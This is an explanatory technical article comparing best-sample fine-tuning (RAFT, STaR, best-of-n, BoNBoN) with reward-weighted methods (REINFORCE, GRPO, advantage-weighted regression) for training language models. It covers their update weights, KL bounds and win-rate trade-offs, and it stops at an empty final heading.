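# Training on the best sample versus weighting by reward size: what each method discards

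## How scored samples become a training target

Large language models first learn to predict text that people wrote. Developers then train them further on text the models produce themselves. The model answers a prompt several times, a scoring procedure grades the answers, and an update to the model's parameters makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Chat assistants learn to follow instructions this way, and reasoning models learn to solve math and programming problems. Some methods use the scores only to pick the best answer, which the model then learns to imitate. Others make each update larger or smaller depending on how well or badly the answer scored.

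The *policy* is the model being trained, treated here as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The *evaluator* scores the responses. It can be a reward model (a second network that predicts which responses people would prefer), a rule that checks the final answer, a set of unit tests, an AI judge or a person. The score is the *measured reward*, which can differ from the *true reward*, the quality the designer wanted to measure. A *group* is the set of responses to one prompt that the evaluator scores together.

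### One update rule, many weights

Write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives to response y after prompt x. A language model builds a response out of tokens (words or pieces of words), so this probability is a product over tokens and its logarithm, the log-likelihood, is a sum. The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which to change the parameters so that y becomes more likely. Almost every method here takes a step along

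g = Σᵢ wᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x),

where the sum runs over the responses in the group and wᵢ is a number that depends on the scores. A positive weight makes a response more likely and a negative weight makes it less likely. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, call this number the gradient coefficient. They describe each training method by three choices: where the responses come from, what scores them, and how the algorithm turns a score into a coefficient. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning is the case where people choose the responses and every coefficient is 1.

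Take one prompt and four responses, with scores of 2.0, 1.9, 0.5 and 0.0. These are the weights under five common rules:

| Rule | Score 2.0 | Score 1.9 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raw reward | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Exponential share, β = 1 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Mean-centred advantage | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| Advantage after standard-deviation normalisation | 1.04 | 0.92 | −0.69 | −1.27 |

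*Winner-only training* raises the likelihood of only the top-scored response or responses, weighted equally. The other rows are forms of *magnitude-weighted training*, which scales each response's update by its reward or by how far that reward is from the others. Exponential weighting gives each response the weight exp(reward/β), then divides it by the group's total weight to get the response's share. A smaller β gives high scores a larger share. At β = 0.1, the top two responses get 0.73 and 0.27, leaving almost nothing for the rest, while at β = 10 all four shares are between 0.22 and 0.27. The last two rows subtract the group's mean score, 1.1, from each score, and the final row then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, about 0.87.

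A response with zero weight can still lose probability, because probabilities sum to one and any gain for the winner must come from other responses. Suppose the four responses were the only possible ones, each with probability ¼ and its own adjustable score inside the model (a logit). A small training step would move each logit in proportion to its response's weight minus a quarter of the total weight. Winner-only training moves the winner's logit by +0.75 and each of the others by −0.25, so the logit of the response that scored 1.9 falls as much as that of the one that scored 0.0. The exponential shares move the four logits by about +0.19, +0.15, −0.15 and −0.19. Mean-centred advantages already sum to zero, so the logits move by the advantages themselves. This toy case captures only the direct effect of the weights. In a real model all responses share the same parameters, so training on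 the winner can also raise the probability of a runner-up that resembles it.

### Loops that imitate the winner

The plainest winner-only method is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, also known as RAFT, for "reward-ranked fine-tuning". The second name comes from Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, who set out this loop:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample K responses to each from the current policy.
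2. Score all the responses with a reward model and keep the highest-scoring one for each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the policy on the kept responses with the ordinary supervised loss, then go back to step 1 with the updated policy.

The loop runs until the measured reward stops rising. Dong and colleagues stress that selection depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten doesn't change which response is selected.

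In *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of a textbook on learning from human feedback, Lambert lists OpenAI's WebGPT and Meta's Llama 2 Chat among the systems whose developers used the procedure, and complains that it has no canonical implementation. For example, developers can keep either the best response to each prompt or the best K responses across all prompts. In Lambert's worked example, with five prompts and four responses to each, keeping the best five overall takes two responses from one prompt and none from another, whose best response scores only 0.6.

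*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced expert iteration, an older related method, and applied it to the board game Hex. A tree search, the "expert", finds strong moves slowly by looking ahead through many lines of play. A neural network, the "apprentice", learns to imitate those moves quickly. The improved network then guides the next search, so the expert gets better too, and the cycle repeats. AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play in chess and Go, trains its network on the results of a similar search, according to *Policy Gradient Search* (2019). In the language-model version, sampling many responses and selecting among them replaces the tree search.

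Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, name expert iteration as an inspiration for their loop, the "Self-Taught Reasoner". The policy writes out its reasoning and an answer once for each problem in a dataset, using greedy decoding (always taking the most probable next token). The loop keeps the attempts whose final answer is correct. For each problem it got wrong, the policy tries again with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. If the new reasoning reaches that answer, the text joins the training set with the hint removed. Fine-tuning then restarts from the original pre-trained model, whereas RAFT would continue from the latest one. The hinted step is open to doubt because Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, report from preliminary experiments that models given the answer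 often write faulty reasoning and then state the correct answer anyway.

*Best-of-n* sampling generates n responses and returns the one with the highest measured reward. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but it has to generate n responses for every prompt. Best-of-n distillation trains the policy so that a single sample resembles what best-of-n would have returned. This requires a measure of the difference between two distributions, usually the *KL divergence*. The KL divergence of p from q is the average of ln[p(y | x)/q(y | x)] over responses drawn from p, measured in nats. With the trained policy as p and the starting policy as q, it measures how far training has moved the model. If the starting policy gave the four responses in the example equal probability, the divergence would be ln 4, or 1.39 nats, for a policy that always produced the winner, but only 0.26 nats for one that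 matched the exponential shares at β = 1.

BOND, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, minimises a weighted sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the policy and the best-of-n distribution. Dai and Du (2026) show in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that the divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the policy gives supervised fine-tuning on winners only. The reverse divergence gives reinforcement learning that weights responses by rank, because the reward is the logarithm of a response's quantile, the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. An iterative version of BOND repeats the procedure with the previous round's model as the new reference.

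### Loops that use the size of the reward

Most magnitude-weighted methods descend from REINFORCE, which Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, trace to a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams. REINFORCE samples responses from the policy, scores them, multiplies each log-likelihood gradient by the reward, takes a step, and samples again. The reward weight comes from differentiating the expected reward on a prompt, which is Σ π(y | x) r(y), summed over all possible responses. Since ∇π = π ∇ log π, the gradient is the average of r(y) ∇ log π(y | x) over responses drawn from the policy. A sampled group gives an estimate of that gradient that is right on average, even if the group is small.

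It is also noisy. In the example the raw weights are 2.0, 1.9, 0.5 and 0.0, so the step directly pushes up a mediocre response that scored 0.5. Adding 10 to every score makes the step push all four up hard, although their relative quality has not changed. The usual fix is to subtract a *baseline* from every reward. Any baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the average of ∇ log π over the policy's own responses is zero. The reward minus the baseline is called the *advantage*. With the group mean as baseline, the response that scored 0.5 has an advantage of −0.6, so the step pushes it down.

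The group mean slightly violates the condition because it includes the response's own reward. A variant called leave-one-out REINFORCE uses the mean of the other responses instead. For the top response in the example, that baseline is 0.8 and the advantage is 1.2. This change only multiplies every mean-centred advantage by N/(N−1), here 4/3. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) drops this factor because it is common to all examples.

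Advantage-weighted regression uses exponential weights, which *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) gives as exp(A/β), where A is the advantage. Subtracting a baseline multiplies every weight in the group by the same factor, so each response's share of the total weight stays the same. Unlike advantages, exponential weights are never negative, so even a bad response gets a small push upward. It becomes less likely only because better responses get a larger push.

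GRPO, short for "group relative policy optimization", comes from *DeepSeekMath*, and developers of reasoning models have used it widely since. Shao and colleagues designed it as a cheaper form of PPO (proximal policy optimization), which trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict rewards and supply the baseline. GRPO gets its baseline from the group:

1. Sample a group of responses to each prompt from the current policy. In *DeepSeekMath* the group has 64.
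2. Score each response, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
3. Use the result as the weight for every token of that response, and take one or more gradient steps, with a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference model.
4. Sample again from the updated policy.

The KL penalty is optional in both families of methods. RAFT can include one by subtracting a multiple of ln[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] from each score before ranking, where π is the current policy and π₀ is the starting policy. A response that the starting policy would rarely have produced then needs a higher score to be selected.

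These loops also differ in how fresh their samples are. Sampling is *on-policy* when the responses come from the same version of the policy that the step will update. Strictly, that requires new samples after every gradient step, as Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. Most developers save time by taking several steps per batch. Because the policy changes between steps, they multiply each term by the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and they clip that ratio so that no sample counts for too much. Xiong and colleagues add the same ratio and clipping to RAFT and call the result RAFT++.

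How recently the responses were sampled can matter as much as the weight rule. Shao and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model twice, both times with weight 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones. One run sampled its responses from the starting model and the other from the current policy. The two did about equally well early on, but the run with fresh samples later scored clearly higher on both benchmarks. Comparing a winner-only method on stale samples with a weighted method on fresh ones therefore gives little evidence about the effect of the weights.

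### Pass/fail rewards and graded rewards

The number of winners in a group depends on the evaluator. A reward model gives graded scores that rarely tie exactly, so winner-only training usually keeps one response per prompt. A checker that returns only pass or fail produces frequent ties, and winner-only training then keeps every passing response. Yao and colleagues describe the mathematical version of RAFT this way. If two of four responses pass, the winner-only weights are 1, 1, 0, 0 and the GRPO weights are 1, 1, −1, −1.

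When all four responses fail, the prompt contributes nothing under either method. Strictly keeping the highest-scoring responses would keep all four, because they tie, so in practice winner-only training also filters out incorrect answers. In GRPO, every advantage is zero, so there is no update. When all four pass, GRPO again makes no update, but winner-only training imitates all four responses.

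With pass/fail rewards, the border between the families depends partly on where the rewards sit relative to zero. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, REINFORCE without a baseline gives weight 1 to passing responses and 0 to failing ones, which is the winner-only rule. Zelikman and colleagues derive STaR's filter from a policy gradient in this way, and Yao and colleagues make the same observation about RAFT. If a failure earns −1 instead, as in Xiong and colleagues' work, the same algorithm lowers the probability of failing responses.

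The two families also differ in more than one way, and a designer can separate these differences. Carrino and colleagues test a form of GRPO that sets every negative advantage to zero. In the graded example, this would give weights of 1.04, 0.92, 0 and 0, which drops the poor responses but preserves the information that the runner-up was nearly as good as the winner.

### What a winner-only target drops

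Most visibly, training on the best sample discards the *losing responses*. In the example it discards three of four, and with a group of 64 and graded scores it discards 63, after the developer has paid to generate and score them all. If every attempt at a prompt fails, there is no response to train on. Zelikman and colleagues found that STaR without the hinted step eventually stops improving because the problems that the policy cannot yet solve supply no training signal.

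Training on only the best sample also discards the *margin*, the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. The winner here beat the runner-up by 0.1, but the winner-only target would have been the same if the runner-up had scored 0.6. Mean-centred advantages would have changed from 0.9 and 0.8 to about 1.2 and −0.2, so training would push the second response's probability down instead of up.

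A winner-only target also discards how much the choice of response matters on one prompt compared with another. Suppose a second prompt draws responses with scores of 0.20, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.00, so the worst is only 0.20 below the best. Its winner still gets weight 1, but its mean-centred advantages are a tenth the size of the first prompt's. Some magnitude-weighted rules lose this information too. Standard-deviation normalisation, for example, restores the second prompt's weights to 1.04, 0.92, −0.69 and −1.27.

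With pass/fail rewards, how much a method trains on each prompt depends on the pass rate p, the probability that a sampled response passes. A winner-only method that pools its accepted responses trains nine times as often on a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9 as on one with a pass rate of 0.1, so the data is mostly easy prompts, where there is least left to learn. Averaging the accepted responses within each prompt first removes this imbalance. On fresh samples, the averaged step follows the gradient of log p, the maximum-likelihood objective in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026). REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of the pass rate by 1, GRPO by 1/√(p(1−p)) and maximum likelihood by 1/p. At a pass rate of 0.1 those factors are 1, 3.3 and 10, and at 0.9 they are 1, 3.3 and 1.1. Davis and Recht take a relaxed view of the choice in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement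 learning?* (2025), comparing it to the choice between log loss and hinge loss, two standard penalties for classification errors. Their comparison covers right-or-wrong rewards, which give every correct response the same score, so there is no difference between correct responses to discard.

Finally, the target doesn't record whether the evaluator was unsure. Three human raters may have split two to one over the top pair, or a reward model may have given 2.0 to a kind of response unlike any in its training data. The winner still enters the dataset with weight 1, the same as a winner that was never in doubt. Magnitude-weighted rules do little better by default, because a score estimates quality without indicating how reliable the estimate is. Shao and colleagues note that every method they compare, including their own, treats the reward signal as fully reliable, although even a carefully annotated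 dataset of mathematical reasoning steps contains about 20% wrong labels. Mean-centring gives responses that scored 2.0 and 1.9 nearly equal weights, which is sensible if the evaluator cannot tell them apart, but it would assign those same weights even if the evaluator were accurate to three decimal places.

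## The case for training only on the best sample

Much of the appeal of winner-only training is that, after the evaluator has picked the winners, the rest is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with the same loss and software that developers already use for examples people wrote. Dong and colleagues made this argument against PPO, which typically holds four models in memory at once: the policy, a reference copy of it, the reward model and the network that predicts rewards. Their method, RAFT, runs its phases separately, so it can load one model at a time. The developer chooses a batch size, a number of responses per prompt, a sampling temperature and, optionally, a KL penalty. The developer can also read the winners before training on them and may notice, for example, that the reward model has started to favour padding. GRPO has since weakened the memory argument, because it needs one model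 fewer than PPO.

Winner-only training also has no negative weights. A winner's log-likelihood can't rise above zero, where its probability is 1, so the upward push fades as the model learns the response. A loser's log-likelihood has no lower limit, so a rule with negative weights can keep pushing it down, and the probability this frees may go to responses that nobody has scored.

Finally, the evaluator only has to rank the responses. A reward model whose scores are on an arbitrary scale is good enough, and so is a judge who can compare two answers but can't score them individually. Stating this advantage precisely requires the distribution of the winning responses.

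### The best-of-n distribution

Take one prompt, and let π₀ be the policy that generates the responses. For a response y, let F(y) be the probability that a fresh response from π₀ scores no higher than y, so the median response has F = 0.5 and the best possible one has F = 1. Suppose for now that scores are continuous and never tie. The winner of n independent draws scores no higher than y only if all n draws do, which happens with probability Fⁿ. The derivative of Fⁿ with respect to F is nFⁿ⁻¹, and this is the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of y:

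πₙ(y) = n F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ π₀(y).

With n = 4, the factor is 4 for the best response, 2.9 for one at the 90th percentile, 0.5 for the median and 0.004 for one at the 10th percentile. Responses above the 63rd percentile gain probability and the rest lose it. With n = 16, the threshold rises to the 83rd percentile, and the median response keeps about 1/2,000 of its probability.

Scores do tie in practice, because the same short answer can turn up twice in a group and a pass/fail checker gives thousands of different responses the same score. The exact formula therefore replaces the derivative with a difference. If F⁻(y) is the probability that a fresh response scores strictly lower than y, then the winning score equals y's score with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove this for the case where every distinct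 response has its own score, which makes the expression the probability of y itself. If several responses share a score and the loop picks among tied winners at random, they divide that probability in proportion to π₀. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), in *BOND*, write the same distribution as π₀Fⁿ⁻¹ times a correction factor. The factor is 1 for the worst response. For a good response that is unlikely to appear twice, it approaches n, which recovers the continuous formula.

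The earlier example had four responses with scores of 2.0, 1.9, 0.5 and 0.0. If these are the only possible responses, all equally likely, and the loop draws four times with replacement, the exact formula gives them winning probabilities of 0.684, 0.254, 0.059 and 0.004. The runner-up gets no weight in any group that contains the top response, but almost a third of groups don't. Over many groups, the target distribution for winner-only training therefore still covers several responses, and the runner-up keeps about its original quarter of the probability.

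### A policy gradient on rank

Supervised training on winners follows the average of ∇ log π(y) over responses drawn from πₙ. By the continuous formula, this equals the average of nFⁿ⁻¹ ∇ log π(y) over responses drawn from π₀. At the start of a training round the policy is π₀, so the expected step equals the REINFORCE step with nFⁿ⁻¹ in place of the reward. On average, training on winners therefore weights each response by an amount that depends only on its rank.

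This also qualifies the claim that nothing gets pushed down. Over the policy's own responses, nFⁿ⁻¹ averages 1, and subtracting a constant baseline of 1 doesn't change the expected gradient. With n = 4, the best response then has an advantage of 3 and the median response an advantage of −0.5. So although no single group produces a negative weight, the expected step is the same as if the median response had one.

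The match with REINFORCE is exact only for the first step. After that, the supervised loss keeps moving the policy towards πₙ, where training stops, while a policy gradient with fresh samples would continue towards always producing the top-ranked response. Repeated rounds narrow this difference. Sessa and colleagues point out that the best of n winners, each from its own group of n, is the best of n² draws. Two perfectly imitated rounds of best-of-4 therefore give best-of-16, and a third gives best-of-64.

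The factor nFⁿ⁻¹ can be written as n·exp((n − 1) ln F), so best-of-n is a case of exponential weighting with ln F as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1), as *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) notes in an appendix. Because of the logarithm, this reward penalizes bad responses more strongly than it separates good ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises it as much as moving from the median to the top.

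### Why the scale of the scores drops out

F(y) depends on the scores only through comparisons between y and other responses to the same prompt. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores, such as multiplying by ten, cubing, or taking the exponential, preserves those comparisons, so F, πₙ, and the expected gradient stay the same. The transformation can even differ from prompt to prompt.

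Magnitude-weighted rules differ in how they respond to changes in the scores. With exponential weighting, multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as cutting β to a tenth, so the top response takes a much larger share of the weight. Standard-deviation normalisation cancels the effect of multiplying every score by ten or adding a constant to each, but not the effect of a nonlinear change. For example, replacing each score with its exponential changes the normalised weights from 1.04, 0.92, −0.69 and −1.27 to 1.12, 0.87, −0.88 and −1.11. Developers who use one of these rules therefore have to decide which version of the score is right, unlike those who train only on the best sample.

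The invariance has limits. It requires a strictly increasing transformation, and capping all scores at 1.5 is not one, since it would tie the top two responses. Adding RAFT's optional KL penalty, which is measured in nats, makes the units of the score matter again. Some implementations pick the best responses across all prompts, which is safe only if the same transformation applies to every prompt. Invariance to scale also doesn't help when an evaluator's error changes the order of the responses.

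### How far selection can move the model

The same formula gives the KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from π₀. The logarithm of the factor is ln n + (n − 1) ln F. Among winners, ln F averages −1/n, so the divergence is

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

By choosing n, a developer limits how far the best-of-n target can lie from the starting model. This limit, measured as KL divergence, depends only on n and not on the prompt, the reward model or the content of the responses. It is 0.64 nats at n = 4 and 1.84 nats at n = 16, and each further doubling of n adds less than 0.7 nats.

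Many researchers treated this expression as the exact divergence until Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound. In their simplest counterexample, a model gives either a good answer or a bad one with equal probability. The true divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit. The gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely response. This is negligible for long answers. With n = 16 and no response more likely than one in a million, the gap is below 0.0005 nats. It can be large for one-word answers. In the four-response example, the true divergence is 0.59 nats and the bound is 0.64.

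The bound limits how far the target can move in one round from the policy that generated that round's samples. Three rounds of best-of-4 can take the target up to 3.17 nats from the original model. The bound also applies to the target distribution, not to the fine-tuned network, which could memorise its one winner per prompt and end up further away.

### The best trade of win rate for divergence

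A *win rate* is the probability that one policy's response beats another's on the same prompt. Best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n + 1) against its own starting model when there are no ties, because each of the n draws and the opponent's single draw is equally likely to be the best, so the opponent wins with probability 1/(n + 1).

The strongest theoretical argument for best-of-n comes from Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. They looked for the policy with the highest win rate against the starting model at a given KL divergence from it. The chance that y beats a fresh response from π₀ is F(y), so a policy's win rate is simply the average of F over its responses. Maximising that average under a KL limit is ordinary KL-penalised reinforcement learning with F as the reward, and the solution multiplies π₀ by exp(cF),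 where a larger c allows a larger divergence. Best-of-n uses ln F where the optimum uses F, and the two give almost the same results. Evaluating their formulas gives these values:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate of best-of-n | Highest possible win rate at that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 88.9% | 89.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 94.1% |

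So on this measure, a more elaborate weighting rule could gain less than one percentage point at n = 2, and almost nothing by n = 16. Beirami and colleagues also cite three earlier experimental studies in which best-of-n gave a better trade-off between win rate and divergence than KL-penalised reinforcement learning.

The theorem rests on substantial assumptions. It assumes that scores are continuous, which is a fair approximation for long responses but a poor one for pass/fail checks. It measures win rate against the starting model, and the same reward both selects the best sample and decides which response wins, so that reward is treated as correct by definition. It also uses KL divergence to represent every unwanted side effect of training. Gui and colleagues question this last assumption because the estimated divergence in their experiments did not reflect large changes in response length.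 They see this as another advantage of best-of-n, since its training uses no divergence estimate that the optimiser could exploit.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) studies selection without training, using an imperfect reward model that can disagree with the true reward on some pairs of typical responses. If such disagreements are rare and n is well tuned, best-of-n achieves the best win rate that any method could reach from the same samples, up to constant factors, and needs no more samples than necessary. Earlier work by Huang and colleagues found best-of-n suboptimal, but it measured success by average true reward and the reward model's error by squared difference. Both measures change when the scores are rescaled, even though best-of-n still picks the same response. The two results are compatible because a reward model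 can order nearly all pairs correctly and still lead to a poor average reward. Tuning n matters in both analyses, since too large an n makes it more likely that the selected response is one the reward model overrates.

### Learning the target from the best and the worst

With unlimited data, training only on the best samples would reach the best-of-n distribution πₙ, since πₙ exactly minimises the supervised loss, but it may not in practice. Gui and colleagues tried it with eight responses per prompt and saw only marginal improvement over the starting model.

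Their alternative, BoNBoN, trains on the best and the worst response in each group. Under the best-of-n distribution, the log-likelihood ratio of the best response to the worst is larger than under π₀ by (n − 1)(ln F_best − ln F_worst). Averaged over groups, this comes to

(n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)),

which is 1 nat for n = 2 and about 18 nats for n = 8. One part of the BoNBoN loss is the squared difference between this number and the change in the ratio that the model has actually made. The number depends only on n, so a group whose best and worst responses scored almost the same gets the same target as a group with a wide spread. The method uses a losing sample, but it is still as indifferent to reward size as RAFT.

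This part of the loss constrains a ratio, so the model can satisfy it by making both responses less likely, as long as the worst one's likelihood falls further. Supporters of winner-only training warn about this weakness. When Gui and colleagues trained with this part alone, the freed probability tended to go to very long responses. BoNBoN therefore adds the ordinary supervised loss on the winner, which keeps the winner's likelihood up. The supervised loss has a weight of 0.005, chosen so that the two parts contribute about equally.

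Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN on dialogue and summarisation with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. On dialogue, it reached a win rate of about 85%, close to the 88.9% ceiling for best-of-8, with little change in response length. DPO and IPO, two established methods that learn from preference pairs, nearly doubled the average length at comparable win rates. The researchers used the same reward model to select training samples and score the results, so the experiment shows how closely BoNBoN matches its target but not how it would perform if the reward model were wrong. The results also support best-of-n as a target more than they support the plain winner-only loss, which had the same target but barely approached it.

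### Where developers use it

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls rejection sampling a standard method for training agents. On software tasks, for instance, developers keep the runs whose code passes the tests and drop the others. Recent reports on large models often describe rejection sampling as one of several training stages, usually after a round of reinforcement learning.

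The best-known case is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek first trained the model with GRPO on reasoning problems, then sampled responses from it and kept only the correct ones. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), and the company added about 200,000 examples of other kinds to improve writing, role-play and other general tasks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B among the models trained with this recipe.

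Fine-tuning on this mixture raised DeepSeek's model from 55.8 to 62.1 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a win-rate benchmark for chat responses. Its score on Aider-Polyglot, a code-editing benchmark, rose from 25.6 to 44.8. DeepSeek credits those gains to the added general and coding data, so they are weak evidence for selection itself. A second round of reinforcement learning then raised the AlpacaEval score to 87.6, a gain about four times as large. DeepSeek proposed rejection sampling for software engineering, where each evaluation takes so long that it slows reinforcement learning.

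Reports from 2026 give other practical reasons:

- *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), on a Tencent model for robots and other physical agents, calls reinforcement learning an expensive way to scale up reasoning. Tencent's researchers drew four responses per query from a model they had already trained with reinforcement learning. They filtered by correctness, quality of reasoning and agreement between samples, and kept about a million examples. They then trained a fresh copy of the pre-trained model on these, because continuing from the old one would have preserved the narrow range of responses it had ended up with.
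- *MintAct* (2026) describes an agent that operates phones, computers and websites. Its developers trained a separate specialist for each domain with reinforcement learning, had an AI judge keep the successful runs, and fine-tuned a single model on all of them. Their reason was to improve every domain while keeping one set of weights.
- *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), on a recommendation model, also uses the stage to merge specialists. It adds that winner-only training preserves useful behaviours that GRPO tends to forget between updates, and that next-token prediction is a smoother objective.

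These reasons match the opening argument that supervised learning is simple and stable, but they have little to do with the win-rate theorem. Most of these developers kept every response that passed a filter, sometimes from a single attempt per task, so they never sampled from the best-of-n distribution. They also didn't treat winner-only training as a replacement for weighted updates. DeepSeek and Tencent both followed it with more reinforcement learning.

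### Narrow wins and wide wins

The main objection to the win-rate argument is that a win by 0.1 counts as much as a win by 2.0. Suppose a policy beats its starting model by 0.1 in 60% of comparisons and loses by 2.0 in the other 40%. Its win rate is 60%, but its average score is 0.74 lower than the starting model's. Gui and colleagues concede that win rate is the wrong measure when rewards have an absolute scale, as a program's running time does. Win rate also gives a trivial prompt the same weight as a high-stakes one.

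Defenders of training only on the best sample say that most chat responses don't come with a numerical score. People compare two responses, and a reward model turns their choices into numbers. Sriraman and Block argue that if comparisons are the only data, it isn't clear that a true numerical reward exists beyond the ranking of responses. In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) add that win rate is closer to what common benchmarks measure and needs no explicit reward model.

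Reward scores usually come from the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the strong assumption that the probability of preferring one response to another is a fixed S-shaped function of the difference in their scores. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the model requires them to prefer A to C about 78% of the time, but real people may not. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove in *Preference learning made easy* that the only evaluations that respect both people's preferences and how often each policy produces each response are win rate and close variants of it. Average reward qualifies if the Bradley–Terry model holds, but otherwise lacks this justification.

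This is a good reply to anyone who wants to average raw scores, but it doesn't justify using ranks, because one can accept that score sizes mean nothing in themselves and still want the strength of a preference to count. Zhang and Ranganath build their win rate from probabilities, so a response that people prefer 52% of the time earns 0.52 of a win, while best-of-n gives it a whole win. If the Bradley–Terry model held for the four example responses, the one that scored 2.0 would beat a random draw from the four 68% of the time, and the one that scored 1.9 would beat it 66% of the time. The two are almost equal by this measure, yet best-of-4 multiplies the probability of the first by 2.7 and leaves that of the second about the same.

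Zhang and Ranganath's analysis doesn't favour imitation either. When a model is fine-tuned on preferred samples, a better loss need not mean a higher win rate, and even a perfect solution may fall short of the highest possible win rate. For example, a single round of best-of-n can't exceed a win rate of n/(n + 1). Directly optimising win rate avoids both problems in theory, but Zhang and Ranganath found that methods of this kind do worse in practice than the theory suggests because they are hard to optimise. In their experiments, successful optimisation predicted performance better than the choice of objective did, which is a point in favour of a supervised loss that is easy to optimise.

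## The case for weighting updates by reward size

A training method that uses reward sizes can change the policy a lot on prompts where some responses are much better than others, and very little where the responses are about equally good. The argument for doing this starts from an objective that many such methods share, which is to raise the average reward without moving far from the starting policy.

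### The best trade between reward and divergence

For one prompt, let π₀ be the starting policy and r(y) the reward of response y. The objective is

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E_π is the average over responses drawn from π, KL(π ‖ π₀) is the KL divergence of π from π₀, and β is the price of one nat of divergence, in units of reward. The policy that maximises J is the starting policy multiplied by an exponential weight:

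π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here Z is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over responses drawn from π₀, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. To check that π* is the best policy, take logarithms and rearrange to get r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy does as well as π*.

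If the four responses in the running example start out equally likely, their exponential shares at β = 1 are exactly this optimum. They raise the average reward from 1.1 to 1.69, with a KL divergence of 0.26 nats from the starting distribution.

### Regression and policy gradients

A language model has too many possible responses for anyone to compute Z exactly, but reward-weighted regression avoids computing it. Supervised training on samples from π* would raise the average of log π(y) over π*. Because π* is π₀ reweighted, a developer can reach the same target by sampling from π₀ and multiplying each response's supervised loss by exp(r(y)/β).

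Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, replaced the reward in the exponent with the advantage. They developed the method for simulated robots and animated characters, with this loop:

1. Run the current policy and store the results in a buffer, along with results from earlier rounds.
2. Train a second network on the buffer to predict the average reward in each situation, which serves as the baseline.
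3. Fit the policy to the buffered actions by supervised learning, giving each the weight exp(A/β), where A is its advantage.

Subtracting a baseline, the prompt's average reward, keeps each response's share of the weight within a prompt the same but changes how much weight each prompt gets, because the method doesn't divide by Z. Without the baseline, at β = 1, responses to a prompt where all score 5 would each get a weight of about 148, and responses to a prompt where all score 0 would each get 1, even though there is nothing to learn from either prompt. With the baseline, all of these weights are 1. Peng and colleagues call the baseline crucial to the method's performance.

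A policy gradient method optimises the same objective, J, directly. Differentiating J gives REINFORCE with r(y) − β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] in place of the reward. At the first step, the policy is still π₀, so the logarithm is zero and the weight is the reward. As a good response becomes more likely, the penalty on it grows. At π*, the penalised reward equals β ln Z for every response, so all the advantages are zero and so is the expected update.

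When β is large, the two methods start in the same direction, because exp(A/β) is close to 1 + A/β and the constant 1 has no effect on average. They also end at the same policy if the network can represent π*. If it can't, regression favours a policy that covers everything π* makes likely, while the policy gradient favours one that avoids whatever π* makes unlikely.

Regression also works with plain rewards as weights, provided they are positive. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) show in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* that each round then multiplies a response's probability by its reward divided by the average reward. For a single prompt, this raises the average reward by the variance of the rewards divided by their mean. If all the responses score the same, the variance is zero and the policy doesn't change. Repeated rounds converge on the best policy if the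 policy can represent any distribution, a condition that real networks meet only approximately.

### Winner-only training as the limit of small β

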